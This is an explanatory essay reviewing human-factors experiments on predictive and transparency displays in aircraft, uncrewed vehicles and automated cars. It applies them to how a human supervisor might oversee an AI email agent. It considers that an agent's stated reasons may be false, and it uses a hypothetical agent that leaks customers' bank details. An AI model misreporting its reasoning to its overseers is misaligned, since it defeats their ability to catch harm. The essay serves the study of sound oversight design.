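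Showing intent also changed how quickly pilots responded to an alert. They maneuvered an average of 42 seconds after the two-minute band appeared on the TCAS display, but 14 seconds after it appeared on the Commanded State display. Barhydt and Hansman suggest that seeing the intruder's heading and target reassured pilots that the alert was justified. If so, intent information sped up the response when it agreed with an alert, though in the first experiment it did not hold pilots back when it contradicted one. A supervisor who treats forecasts this way would catch more harmful actions in time but would not intervene needlessly any less often. This is only a possibility, because the comparison rests on different pilots and only ten cases of the harmless intruder.

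The longer look-ahead did not measurably improve safety. Pilots had about as many violations with the two-minute band as with the long-range one, and they waited more than a minute to act after a long-range alert, which they may have thought came too early. When asked how far ahead a display should warn them, they gave answers between 1.5 and 5 minutes. *Threat perception while viewing single intruder conflicts on a cockpit display* reports an experiment with photographs of a traffic display, in which the time left until the closest approach was the main factor in how threatening pilots found an intruder. Pilots may therefore not feel that an alert about a distant conflict is urgent, even when it is accurate.

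### A predictor that is always right

Wickens and Morphew (1997), in *Predictive Features of a Cockpit Traffic Display*, added forecasts in smaller steps. Their baseline display drew a line from the nose of the pilot's own aircraft to show where it would be over the next 45 seconds. The second display drew such a line for the intruder as well. The third added a "threat vector", which worked as follows:

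1. The computer found the point on the pilot's own line where the intruder would be closest.
2. From that point it drew a line toward the intruder, as long as the radius of the protected zone that the intruder must not enter.
3. If the tip touched the intruder's line, the intruder was going to enter the zone.
4. As the moment approached, the vector slid down the pilot's own line toward the aircraft symbol, showing how much time was left.

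The pilot could see what would otherwise have to be worked out in the head. The abstract lists eighteen pilots, but the method section lists fifteen, which matches the statistics. All were flight instructors, with an average of 341 flight hours and far less experience than Barhydt and Hansman's airline pilots.

Each pilot flew 60 short trials with one intruder. Wickens and Morphew counted actual conflicts, in which the intruder entered the protected zone, and predicted conflicts, in which it would enter the zone unless someone changed course. Both kinds became rarer with each addition to the display. The effect was statistically significant for predicted conflicts (p < .01) but only marginal for actual conflicts (p = .09).

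The strong result is partly about timing. A pilot avoids a predicted conflict by changing course before the projected paths come too close, and the third display showed exactly when that was about to happen, so it is unsurprising that pilots did better on this measure. The marginal result comes closer to measuring intervention quality. Like Barhydt and Hansman's violation counts, it suggests a benefit but is far from conclusive.

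Pilots rated the mental demand significantly lower with the added forecasts. They also had to watch for faint ellipses at the top of the screen, which stood in for looking out of the window. If the forecasts had let pilots spend less time looking at the traffic, they should have spotted the ellipses sooner. But they took about 4.1 seconds and noticed roughly 70 percent of the ellipses with each of the three displays. So the forecasts made the traffic easier to think about, but gave pilots no measurable time to look elsewhere. The extra lines didn't take attention away either, which had been a worry.

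Pilots flew longer routes with the threat vector than with the two predictor lines alone, and they tended to turn more. The safety counts don't include these drawbacks, though some of the turning presumably prevented conflicts. The experiment could hardly show how much of it was needless, because nine of every ten trials contained a real conflict, so a pilot who dodged every intruder would usually have been right.

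The forecasts in this experiment were also easy to get right, because the intruder never changed its speed, heading or planned altitude. The pilots were told this in their instructions. An AI agent is much harder to predict.

### A predictor that is sometimes wrong

*Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance* (Wickens, Gempler and Morphew, 2000) reports two experiments. The first again found that adding forecasts improved performance and lowered mental workload. In the second, the predictor was sometimes wrong, and the pilots knew how unreliable it was.

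The display showed pilots both the intruder's actual position, which Wickens and colleagues call the raw data, and a predictor symbol marking where it was supposed to go. A pilott who looked only at the predictor would be fully exposed to its errors, while one who looked only at the raw data would avoid those errors but get no help from the predictions. Wickens and colleagues treated the way pilots divided their attention between the two as a sign of trust.

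The errors damaged performance "to some extent", so pilots must have been relying on the predictor a good deal. The damage was greater when the wrong forecast concerned a complex encounter, which makes sense because that is where pilots most need help and can least easily see that it is wrong. Still, pilots seemed to divide their attention fairly well given how often the predictor failed. This is encouraging because it suggests that people can use an imperfect forecast without either trusting it completely or ignoring it.

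That was easier for the pilots than it might be for the office manager, because they had been told about the unreliability and had the raw data on the same screen. They could see within seconds that an intruder was not following its predicted path, much as an operator could catch a misaligned phantom robot by pausing. The manager who sees a forecast of an email has no moving symbol to compare it with, only the agent's files and drafts, which take much longer to check.

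Knowing that a forecast can be wrong may matter most before its first error. *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention* (Wickens and Xu, 2002), a review of research on imperfect automation, separates the effects of an aid's first failure from those of later ones. *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) explains the difference: people who have never seen an alarm miss a danger may stop checking for themselves, so they are very unlikely to catch the first one it misses. Wickens and Xu also found only a weak link between how reliable an aid is and how much it helps when right or hurts when wrong. Designers therefore can't assume that halving the number of errors in a forecast will halve the damage each error does.

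A wrong forecast can also be worse than none. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, people used an aid to diagnose problems, and their accuracy fell much more when the aid gave wrong advice than when it stopped working. The task did not involve traffic, but the same could easily happen to a pilot who sees a line showing another aircraft passing safely and looks less carefully than they would have without it. The paper recommends that an aid indicate when its confidence is low. A traffic display could do this by drawing a range of possible future positions instead of a single line.

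### The price of a longer look-ahead

The further ahead a computer predicts, the more time there is for wind, turbulence or a decision by the crew to change the outcome. Colcombe points out that an alarm that predicts only moments ahead could be 100 percent accurate, but would leave the pilot little time to get clear.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes two tools that have warned American air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. Conflict Alert extends each aircraft's present speed and heading and warns two to three minutes ahead. Conflict Probe also uses flight plans and looks up to 20 minutes ahead, but controllers generally believed that it produced too many false or nuisance alerts.

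Whether an early but doubtful warning is worth acting on depends partly on what the action costs. For the small turns considered earlier, the extra distance flown on the way out is about

*d*² / (2 *v* *t*).

An aircraft at 360 knots that shifts 2 nautical miles sideways flies about 0.17 extra nautical miles if it turns two minutes ahead, and 0.33 if it turns one minute ahead. If the pilot could use the extra minute to learn which alerts were real, and turn only for those, then turning early for every alert would save distance only if more than half of the alerts were real. With one real alert in five, the early turns would add two and a half times as much distance as the late ones. Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that well over half of the alerts may be false in some systems used by controllers.

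This leaves out safety, which can justify many wasted detours, but only if the extra minute of warning actually makes pilots safer. In Barhydt and Hansman's experiments, the safety gain was large when pilots would otherwise have had less than a minute, but there was no detectable gain when they already had more than two. Barhydt and Hansman acknowledged that longer warnings would probably cause more false alarms and unnecessary maneuvers, but they didn't test this properly, because their long-range alerts came in situations built around real conflicts.

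False alerts also change how people respond to true ones. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on a target while watching a small traffic display with an alert. In the first experiment, the alert missed 10 of 46 conflicts and went off for 10 of 34 harmless aircraft. In the second, a more sensitive alert missed only 4 conflicts but went off for 16 harmless aircraft. Pilots complied less with the more sensitive alert, but they detected conflicts more accurately and tracked the target better. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers are justified in accepting some extra false alarms to avoid misses. In Colcombe's dissertation, which describes four experiments with the same kind of alert, more false alarms instead went with worse tracking, and also with poorer memory. It is therefore unsettled how false alarms affect whatever else the person is doing.

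More than half of the aircraft in those experiments were on a collision course, which makes any alert look more reliable than it would be in real traffic. With the more sensitive setting, 42 of 58 alerts were real. If only one aircraft in a hundred were a threat and the alert's error rates stayed the same, about one alert in 52 would be real. The share in real traffic should be higher than that, because many aircraft are too far away to ever set off an alert. Rein and colleagues faced the same problem of which aircraft to count when judging whether Conflict Probe was good enough. They combined 12 studies and estimated that an aid has to be right about 65 percent of the time before it improves performance, with a wide uncertainty range of 39 to 72 percent. Conflict Probe met the 65 percent threshold if they counted all the pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored, but not if they counted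 none.

The supervisor of an AI agent may need a quite different look-ahead from a pilot's two minutes, much of which an aircraft needs just to move out of the way. The office manager can stop an email with one click, so a forecast shown just before sending can be early enough if the agent waits while the manager reads it. A longer look-ahead would help mainly when harm builds up over several steps, or when an early step, such as deleting the only copy of a file, removes a remedy the manager would need later.

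## Reasons versus projections in the supervision of uncrewed vehicles

People who supervise uncrewed vehicles, such as drones, ground robots and boats, can usually change what the vehicles do, whereas the pilots in those experiments could not change what the other aircraft did. In a typical experiment, a software agent proposes a plan for which vehicle should carry out a mission, and the participant accepts it or chooses another. The participant is in roughly the same position as the office manager who receives an approval request. Researchers have also varied what the display contains, often adding the agent's reasons at one step and its projections at the next, so these experiments compare reasons and projections more directly than the cockpit studies do.

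### Three levels of transparency

Many of the experiments follow a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, took Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what a person knows, and turned them into three kinds of information that a display can provide:

- Level 1 is the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
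- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain those projections are.

Level 1 gives the email agent's next action, such as "reply with 'Invoices September' attached", so it already contains a forecast. Level 2 adds the reason for the action, such as "the title matches the month in the request", and level 3 adds its effect, such as "the customer will receive the bank details of thirty-nine other companies".

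In Endsley's account, each level of awareness builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues did not require this of their displays, and suggested that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action (level 1) and the projected outcome (level 3). They expected most added information to increase workload, since the operator has to read it, but thought a projection could offset some of the increase by doing a calculation for the operator.

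To judge a display, Chen and colleagues sorted the operator's decisions by whether the agent was right. Refusing a bad plan is a correct rejection, which corresponds to stopping a harmful action. Accepting a good plan is a correct acceptance, and refusing one is a needless intervention. They did not expect more transparency to always raise trust, because a display that reveals an agent to be unreliable should lower it.

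### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles through a series of military missions. For each mission, the agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as the alternative, but Plan B was sometimes better. Participants had to weigh the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities against the commander's intent. They also received four intelligence messages beforehand, only two of which mattered.

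Everyone saw the plan. A fuller display added the agent's reasoning, in a text box and a round graphic with a wedge for each factor. The fullest display also marked what the agent was unsure of by making the relevant wedge or vehicle icon transparent and adding a note such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defense research agency, gives the results. The percentages for the plan alone follow from the differences it reports.

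| | Plan only | Plan and reasoning | Plan, reasoning and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Bad plans refused | 55% | 67% | 81% |

Showing the reasoning produced nearly all of the improvement in accepting good plans, and the two percentage points gained by adding uncertainty notes were not significant. Both additions helped participants refuse bad plans, the uncertainty notes slightly more than the reasoning. With the fullest display, participants accepted 19 of every 100 bad plans instead of 45 and refused 11 of every 100 good ones instead of 24. Response times and workload did not differ measurably among the three displays.

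The note about fog marks a weak step in the agent's reasoning, so it is more like a caveat attached to an explanation than a projection of an outcome. Forecasting therefore doesn't explain the second gain, even though uncertainty belongs to level 3. The notes also did more than make people warier, because warier participants would have refused more of the good plans too.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) also studied an agent that helps people defend a base with a mixed team of vehicles. Bhaskara describes a 2016 version that added projection and uncertainty in separate steps. All participants saw the agent's reasoning. A second display added a projection, for example that one aircraft would arrive first. A third added the uncertainty and the assumption the agent had made to deal with it, for example that the search would be quick.

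Participants accepted good plans most often when the screen showed everything and least often when it showed only the reasoning. They rated the display with the projection as the most usable and the one with uncertainty as the least usable. This design could have shown what a projection adds to an explanation, but the 2016 paper gave neither full results nor significance tests, so how much it adds is unclear.

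Later reviewers disagree about whether such displays slow people down. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) lists both Mercado's and Stowers's work among the studies in which accuracy improved without increasing time or workload. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reports slower responses in one experiment where people controlled several uncrewed vehicles.

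### The missing combination

van de Merwe and colleagues searched systematically for experiments published from 2000 to the start of January 2021 and found 17 that met their criteria. All 17 went from less information to more. In the three-level experiments this meant adding projections or uncertainty to a display that already contained reasoning. Bhaskara had pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested Chen and colleagues' suggestion of showing the action and its outcome without the reasons.

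A table of Mercado's figures for accepting good plans makes the gap visible, if the uncertainty notes stand in for a projection:

| | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 76% | not tested |
| With reasoning | 87% | 89% |

The figure for the untested condition could be 77 percent or 88 percent without contradicting the other three. At 77 percent, projections would be nearly useless for this purpose. At 88 percent, a projection would help as much as the reasoning, and its gain would look small only because the reasoning had already provided the same benefit. A designer with room for one extra line on the screen would draw opposite conclusions from the two cases. The second case is plausible because in Barhydt and Hansman's cockpit experiment, intent symbols and a conflict band each seemed to help, but adding one to the other helped little more.

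The order matters for language-model agents because their stated reasons may be false, and rollouts can produce a forecast without them. An experiment that always provides an accurate explanation doesn't show how useful a forecast is without one.

Adding levels one after another also confounds the kind of information with the amount, because the display with the projection is usually the most crowded. Bhaskara describes another experiment, in which participants guided a convoy and an agent recommended route changes. Seeing a reason such as "dense fog" led them to accept fewer bad recommendations. Adding the time of the fog report, which is more explanation and not a projection, removed that improvement. A level 3 display may therefore fail because of the projection or because of the extra reading.

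### Explaining the forecast

Shayne Loft and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have run several experiments on a simpler task. Participants pick the better of two vehicles to send to a search area by comparing travel time, fuel consumption and how easily an enemy could discover each vehicle. The weight of each factor varies between missions, and conditions such as thunderstorms change the figures. An aid called the Recommender does the calculations and proposes a vehicle. It makes mistakes when it overlooks a condition or miscalculates the condition's effect.

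*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 193 people that compared a display of levels 1 and 2 with a display of all three levels. Both displays gave each vehicle's final scores, including its travel time adjusted for the weather. The three-level display also showed which conditions the Recommender had counted and how much each had changed the score.

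These labels are misleading for a comparison of reasons with forecasts, because they suggest that the projection was the new part. Both groups saw a travel time that allowed for the weather, which is a forecast. The fuller display added mostly an explanation of how the Recommender had arrived at that time. The experiment therefore comes fairly close to varying the reason while holding the forecast fixed.

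With the explanation, correct acceptances rose from 88 to 94 percent, under a strict rule that also required participants to judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate. The average time for a correct decision fell from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds, and workload fell from 57.6 to 53.0 on a 100-point scale. Gegoff and colleagues think that graphs and icons saved time and effort because they are quicker to take in than text. But participants did not refuse bad plans any more often.

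Tatasciore and colleagues found the same imbalance with 131 students, who each completed 200 missions with a Recommender that was right three times in four. For half of the missions, the display showed only how the Recommender weighted the three factors. For the other half, it also showed the scores and the calculation, so the students saw reasons and projections together. With the fuller display, correct acceptances rose from about 86 to 91 percent, while correct rejections were essentially unchanged, at 73 percent compared with 72. Decisions were about a second faster, and participants reported slightly less workload and more trust.

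In 100 such missions, 75 recommendations are right and 25 are wrong. With the fuller display, the operator would refuse about four fewer good plans but catch practically no more bad ones. Participants became better overall at telling good advice from bad, but they also became more inclined to agree. The display would therefore help a supervisor who mainly wants to avoid disturbing the agent, but it would be of little use for stopping harm.

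Other results from the group are less favorable. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants could check the advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. More transparency did not make their decisions more accurate, but it did lead them to check less, which the researchers count as a benefit. That seems fair as long as accuracy holds up, but checking less would be worrying in someone watching for rare errors. Higher financial stakes did lead participants to reject more of the bad advice, although they also checked more and reported a higher workload.

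van de Merwe and colleagues found no experiment in which transparency made decisions less accurate. Tatasciore and colleagues do cite one, which Bhaskara and others published in 2021. There, more transparency lowered correct rejections and made participants worse at distinguishing good advice from bad.

### When the display inherits the mistake

Fuller displays helped Mercado's participants refuse bad plans, but did not help the Western Australian students do so. One likely reason is that the supporting information in Mercado's experiment was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A participant who read it carefully could see that the agent had drawn the wrong conclusion from correct facts.

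The Recommender's mistakes, by contrast, carried through to the display. If it overlooked a storm, the travel time on the graph was wrong, and the table might label the slower vehicle as the better one. Participants could still catch the error by comparing the graph with the map, which showed the storm. But a participant who looked only at the graph would see figures that supported a bad plan. No experiment has varied this difference directly, and the two tasks differ in other ways, so its effect remains a guess.

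Similarly, if the email agent mistakes the customer for the company's auditor, a level 3 display that bases its forecast on this belief will repeat the mistake. A level 3 display can reveal the mistake if its forecast comes instead from a program that looks up the recipient's address in the customer list and opens the attachment. That program can report that a customer is about to receive other customers' bank details.

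Participants may also look less carefully when the agent is usually right. With Gegoff and colleagues' fuller display, participants refused 76 percent of bad plans when the Recommender was right in 65 percent of missions, but only 65 percent of bad plans when it was right in 90 percent of missions. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants stopped examining the extra information closely, but did not track where participants looked. In the earlier worked example, 98 percent of the email agent's actions were harmless, which would probably make a supervisor even less attentive.

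Marking the doubtful recommendations made no difference to overall accuracy. Tatasciore and colleagues gave about half of their participants a confidence rating with each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant a 90 percent chance of being right and "somewhat confident" a 60 percent chance. Participants refused more bad plans when confidence was lower (74 percent against 64 percent), but they also accepted fewer good ones (87 percent against 91 percent). The ratings changed how readily people agreed without making them better at spotting errors.

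The uncertainty notes in Mercado's experiment did better, perhaps because they were more specific. Someone who reads that the effect of fog is uncertain knows what to check, whereas a rating of 60 percent gives only a general reason for caution. If specificity is the reason, a forecast for the office manager should name the doubtful attachment or recipient as well as give the probability that the email is safe.

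Chen and colleagues thought that reasons might be dispensable under time pressure. Tatasciore and Loft studied time pressure in a similar vehicle task in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, but their fuller display again combined reasons and projections. In a more recent experiment, described in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), 73 students completed 150 missions. The experiment tested whether people should choose for themselves how much information to see, and its fixed displays again contrasted low with high transparency.

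### Monitoring and supervising over longer periods

Most of the experiments so far paused for a person to decide on each plan. In others, the vehicle or machine carries on while a person watches, which is closer to supervising an agent that works through an inbox on its own.

The clearest gain from a projection comes from an experiment of this kind, published by Selkowitz and others in 2016. Participants monitored a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. According to Bhaskara, the first of four groups of displays showed basic information about the robot's status, and the others successively added its reasoning, its predicted outcomes and its uncertainty. The predicted outcomes appeared simply as one, two or three red blocks, which showed how heavily an action would use up a resource. The experimenters paused the simulation to ask participants about the robot's situation.

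Participants answered questions about what would happen next better when the screen showed predicted outcomes than when it showed reasoning alone. These questions partly tested reading, since the display contained much of the information needed to answer them. More surprisingly, participants also answered questions about the robot's reasoning better, although the projection gave no further reasons. Perhaps people find it easier to understand why a machine is doing something when they can see the likely result. Adding information about uncertainty did not improve their answers further.

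The participants could not intervene, so it is unknown whether they would have made better decisions. *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2015), which reports an earlier experiment with the robot, found that more transparency did not improve situation awareness, although it concluded that transparency helped people calibrate their trust without excessive workload.

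A projection is of little use if the supervisor could have worked it out anyway. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a robot follow a track and put it back when it strayed. The robot gave messages such as "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left." For some participants, the message also explained that the turn would avoid a collision. The added explanation did not improve their situation awareness or performance, and the longer messages were associated with a higher workload. Guessing why a robot turns away from a visible obstacle is much easier than guessing the contents of a spreadsheet that the manager hasn't opened.

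In another experiment, more prediction may have done harm. Wright, Boyce and colleagues (2015) asked participants to choose routes for a team of soldiers, who had to reach their destination with enough supplies left (*The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning*). The simplest display colored the routes by difficulty. A fuller one showed the resources each stretch would require, and the fullest also predicted how a choice would affect supplies for the whole mission.

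When participants had to manage only the soldiers' energy, consumption was about the same with all three displays. In a second experiment, they also had to manage a robot's battery and fuel. They used the most fuel with the colored routes. They also used significantly more fuel with the whole-mission prediction than with the fuller display that lacked it. Battery use showed no such difference. Participants with the most information disagreed about which part was most useful, and many preferred parts that were unsuitable for completing the mission.

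Again, the labels are misleading about what the experiment compared. The resources a stretch will require are already a forecast, so the last step extended the forecast further ahead rather than introducing one. The result is evidence only against adding a second, longer forecast to an already busy screen, not against forecasts in general.

van de Merwe and colleagues nevertheless see an overall trend in favor of transparency, mainly when people respond to proposals or supervise a system in which they can intervene. They report, for example, that people who supervised drones had better situation awareness and a lower workload when the display included information about a drone's capabilities, such as its previous, present or projected flight path. They are less sure about pure monitoring. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other laypeople, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 participants.

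The most realistic supervisors in the review were licensed nuclear plant operators, who took part in three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson. In the first two, operators saw automatic activity displayed next to the components concerned, had separate displays for detailed monitoring, and heard spoken messages. They responded faster, detected more deviations and found the task less complex. In the third, an agent carried out a whole plant start-up by itself, and dedicated displays listed its past, current and upcoming actions. These displays did not improve situation awareness or workload, and operators noticed fewer deviations in the plant than they did without them.

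van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not keep up with both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. An office manager who has customers' messages on one screen and a running list of the agent's next steps on another could easily run into the same problem.

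## Automated cars that announce a maneuver before or after it

In most of the experiments with uncrewed vehicles, operators saw reasons and projections together, before they made a decision. An automated car can also give its message after it has acted, so researchers can present much the same message before or after a maneuver and test whether the timing matters.

Some participants in these experiments are passengers in a car that handles the whole trip, and they only have to judge the ride. Others sit in a car that drives itself within limits, and they must take over when it reaches those limits. Their role is much closer to that of the office manager, who may be on the phone while the email agent works.

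### The same message, before and after

In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) took 32 people through four simulator drives. Each drive lasted 6 to 8 minutes and contained three unexpected events, such as an approaching police vehicle. In one drive, the car gave no messages. In another, a recorded voice gave a message 7 seconds before each maneuver, and in a third, within a second after it. In the fourth, the voice described the coming maneuver and then asked the participant to approve or refuse it.

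Participants reported significantly more trust when the message came before the maneuver than in any of the other three drives. They also preferred the early message to silence and to the request for permission. Giving a message did not in itself improve trust or preference, since the average of the early and late drives was no better than silence. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly among the four drives.

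Du and colleagues think timing explains why earlier studies disagreed. In three experiments, cars gave their messages in advance, and trust or acceptance was higher. In a fourth, the car explained itself only after asking the driver to take over. Participants felt they understood the system better, but their trust did not rise significantly.

The content of the messages did not stay quite the same, though:

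| Before the maneuver | After the maneuver |
|---|---|
| "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." | "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." |
| "Emergency vehicle approaching. Stopping." | "Emergency vehicle on shoulder, changed lanes." |
| "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead." | "Rerouted. Identified road obstruction." |

Du and colleagues matched the types of event across drives, but each specific event occurred in only one kind of drive. The obstruction in the late drive was a truck that had stopped abruptly, which may be more alarming than an oversized vehicle. Some of the difference in trust could therefore come from the events themselves.

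Even with identical events, the comparison would not show that people need reasons early, because the benefit of the early message could come entirely from its forecast of what the car will do. Each message names both a cause and an action. Before the maneuver, "Stopping" is a forecast, but afterwards the passenger has already felt the car stop, so only the reason is new. A drive with only the word "Stopping" 7 seconds before the maneuver would have helped to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the reason.

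The request for permission resembles an approval request from an AI agent. Participants rated the car that asked as less intelligent than the one that announced its maneuver, perhaps because it seemed unable to decide for itself. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, they placed the request about as high as the early announcement and above the late one. We can't tell from either result whether the requests led to good decisions, because the car's actions were reasonable in every event and any refusal would have been a needless intervention.

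### What the car is doing and why

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested the forecast and the reason separately and together. In the study, 64 students steered a simulated car that braked by itself when something appeared in the road, such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the fourth heard nothing.

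This design includes a forecast of the action without a reason, which the experiments with uncrewed vehicles lacked. Students who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times on the 12-kilometer course, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard the full sentence. Hearing only "Obstacle ahead" made no difference compared with hearing nothing. According to the paper's abstract, giving reasons led to better driving, but that is true only in comparison with giving the forecast alone.

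Koo and colleagues offer a plausible but untested explanation, suggesting that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive and steered less carefully. The finding itself is also less solid than it looks, because the study recorded six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only the road-edge count showed a significant effect. If there were no real differences, a result this strong would occur by chance about 1 percent of the time on a single measure, but about 6 percent of the time on at least one of six independent measures.

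The forecast was also poor because it came one second ahead and announced something the driver was about to feel anyway. "Obstacle ahead", which counts as the reason, alerted drivers to something they might not have seen. A supervisor could reasonably conclude that learning about the obstacle is more useful than learning about the braking, regardless of which one the designer calls an explanation.

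Students who heard the full sentence had the fewest road-edge excursions but the most negative emotions. Koo and colleagues attributed those emotions to having too much to take in at once. Messages that gave a reason, however, made students more accepting of the system.

### Drawing the planned path

A car can also draw its intentions on the windshield. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, tested three kinds of drawing, which correspond to three stages in a self-driving car's software:

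- **Detection:** colored shapes over the pedestrians, vehicles and signs the car has recognized.
- **Prediction:** circles above pedestrians, showing whether the car expects them to cross, and arrows for where other vehicles will go.
- **Planned maneuver:** arrows on the road for the car's own path.

The arrows changed color with the car's certainty, and a yellow circle meant that a pedestrian's intention was unclear.

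In the online experiment, 216 people each watched one video of a drive through a busy German city and imagined sitting in the car. Each video had one of the eight possible combinations of the three kinds of drawing, from none to all three, so the effect of each kind can be separated from the others.

| | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Mental load, for predictions of others (1 to 20) | 9.89 | 12.40 |
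| Trust, for the planned path (1 to 5) | 3.54 | 3.11 |

Both differences were significant. Self-rated situation awareness did not differ overall, but self-ratings are a weaker test than asking participants what will happen next. More surprisingly, participants who saw the planned path did not find the car's next action any clearer than those who didn't, perhaps because it was usually obvious from looking at the street.

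A smaller result from Colley and colleagues fits with Koo and colleagues' experiment. Seeing what the car had detected raised participants' ratings of how well they understood the situation, but only when the screen also showed the planned path. An arrow that bends left probably makes more sense next to a highlighted pedestrian. The effect was barely significant, and Colley and colleagues ran many tests, so it is only weak evidence.

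The lower trust is not necessarily bad. Participants who saw the predictions also thought the car recognized fewer pedestrians, rating it 4.51 out of 7 instead of 5.65. Real software judged the pedestrians' intentions, and its output was sometimes uncertain. People who saw no drawings may have assumed the car noticed everything, and Colley and colleagues see signs of such excessive trust in their results. Whether the lower ratings were more accurate depends on how often the software was wrong.

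It is also unclear whether showing a planned path generally lowers trust. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, ran two further online studies, one with a simulation and 280 people, the other with video from a real prototype and 238 people. This time the planned path increased trust, and drawing the predicted paths of other road users made participants feel safer. A change in method may partly explain the different result on trust, since the researchers drew the vehicles' paths by hand in the 2022 study, while the prototype video used working prediction and planning software.

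*How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021) reports a virtual reality experiment with 20 people that compared four ways of presenting a critical situation. All four increased trust and perceived safety compared with no display, but they hardly differed from each other. A carmaker can learn from ratings like these that passengers want to see something, but the ratings are little help in choosing what to show.

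### Takeovers near the automation's limits

Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues list the stages a driver must complete, in a short time, to take over from an automated car: look up from whatever else they were doing, work out what is going on and decide what to do, get their hands and feet to the controls, and then act. An early warning can let the driver complete the first two stages while the car can still handle the situation.

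Several research groups have tried to provide such a warning by displaying the automation's uncertainty. *Feeling Uncertain* (Krüger, Driessen and colleagues, 2020) describes three of these displays. One was a confused face with open palms. Another, which Helldin and others tested in 2013, was a row of seven bars that filled up as the car's confidence rose. The third showed a heartbeat that sped up from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the car became less reliable.

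The confused face comes from Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*. Their participants worked on other tasks while a simulated car drove itself, with either high or low reliability. When the automation failed, drivers who had been shown the face kept a longer time to collision than drivers who had not. They also had better situation awareness and knew more about the system's fallibility. Helldin and others found that drivers with the confidence bars took over faster.

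Kunze and colleagues (2019), in *Automation transparency*, likewise found that showing uncertainty led to safer takeovers, and that drivers changed where they looked depending on how uncertain the car was. But their visual display significantly increased workload and interfered with other tasks. In a follow-up that Krüger and colleagues describe, Kunze's group moved the information to the driver's peripheral vision and added a vibrating seat for the highest level of uncertainty. Workload was lower than with the visual display, and takeovers were better.

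These displays show only that the car may soon fail, not what it will do. In this they resemble the confidence ratings that did not help people spot bad recommendations about uncrewed vehicles. Drivers probably benefited more because they could look up and see the road. A driver can usually identify the problem within a second or two, so the display doesn't have to. A row of bars next to the email agent's draft would help the office manager only if a quick look at the draft revealed what was wrong, which it might not with a spreadsheet called "Invoices September".

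More recent work continues to vary the warning itself. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) reports two studies in which people typed text or searched a screen while a semi-automated car drove through rural and urban areas. The studies varied how much time drivers had to respond to a takeover request and whether it appeared at eye level or lower down. These choices affect how well an alert works, but they don't show the driver the car's planned path.

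### Early and vague or late and precise

When a system is unsure, it can be designed to warn people anyway or to wait until it is certain. Krüger and colleagues, from Delft University of Technology and Honda's research institute in Germany, compared these two policies. Fourteen drivers wore a belt with 16 small motors that vibrated on the side another vehicle was approaching from. The vibration grew stronger as the time to collision decreased.

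The drivers were told to keep to 120 kilometers per hour on a two-lane highway, in fog that limited their view to 33 meters. In some runs, the car's sensors could also identify another vehicle's lane only within 33 meters. Beyond that, they could detect a vehicle ahead or behind but not which lane it was in. The belt then either stayed still until the sensors identified the lane, or swept the vibration back and forth across both lanes. The sweep is a simple tactile range display, because it covers two possible positions instead of one.

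Krüger and colleagues measured the shortest time to collision in each encounter with a slow vehicle in the driver's own lane. These vehicles drove at 80 kilometers per hour, so the gap closed at about 11 meters per second. A warning at 33 meters therefore left about 3 seconds, while the vague warning could begin 9 seconds ahead.

| Warning | Time left when it begins | Smallest time to collision, on average |
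|---|---|---|
| Exact lane, only when certain | About 3 seconds | 1.24 seconds |
| Both lanes first, exact lane once certain | 9 seconds | 2.59 seconds |
| Exact lane from the start | 9 seconds | 3.92 seconds |

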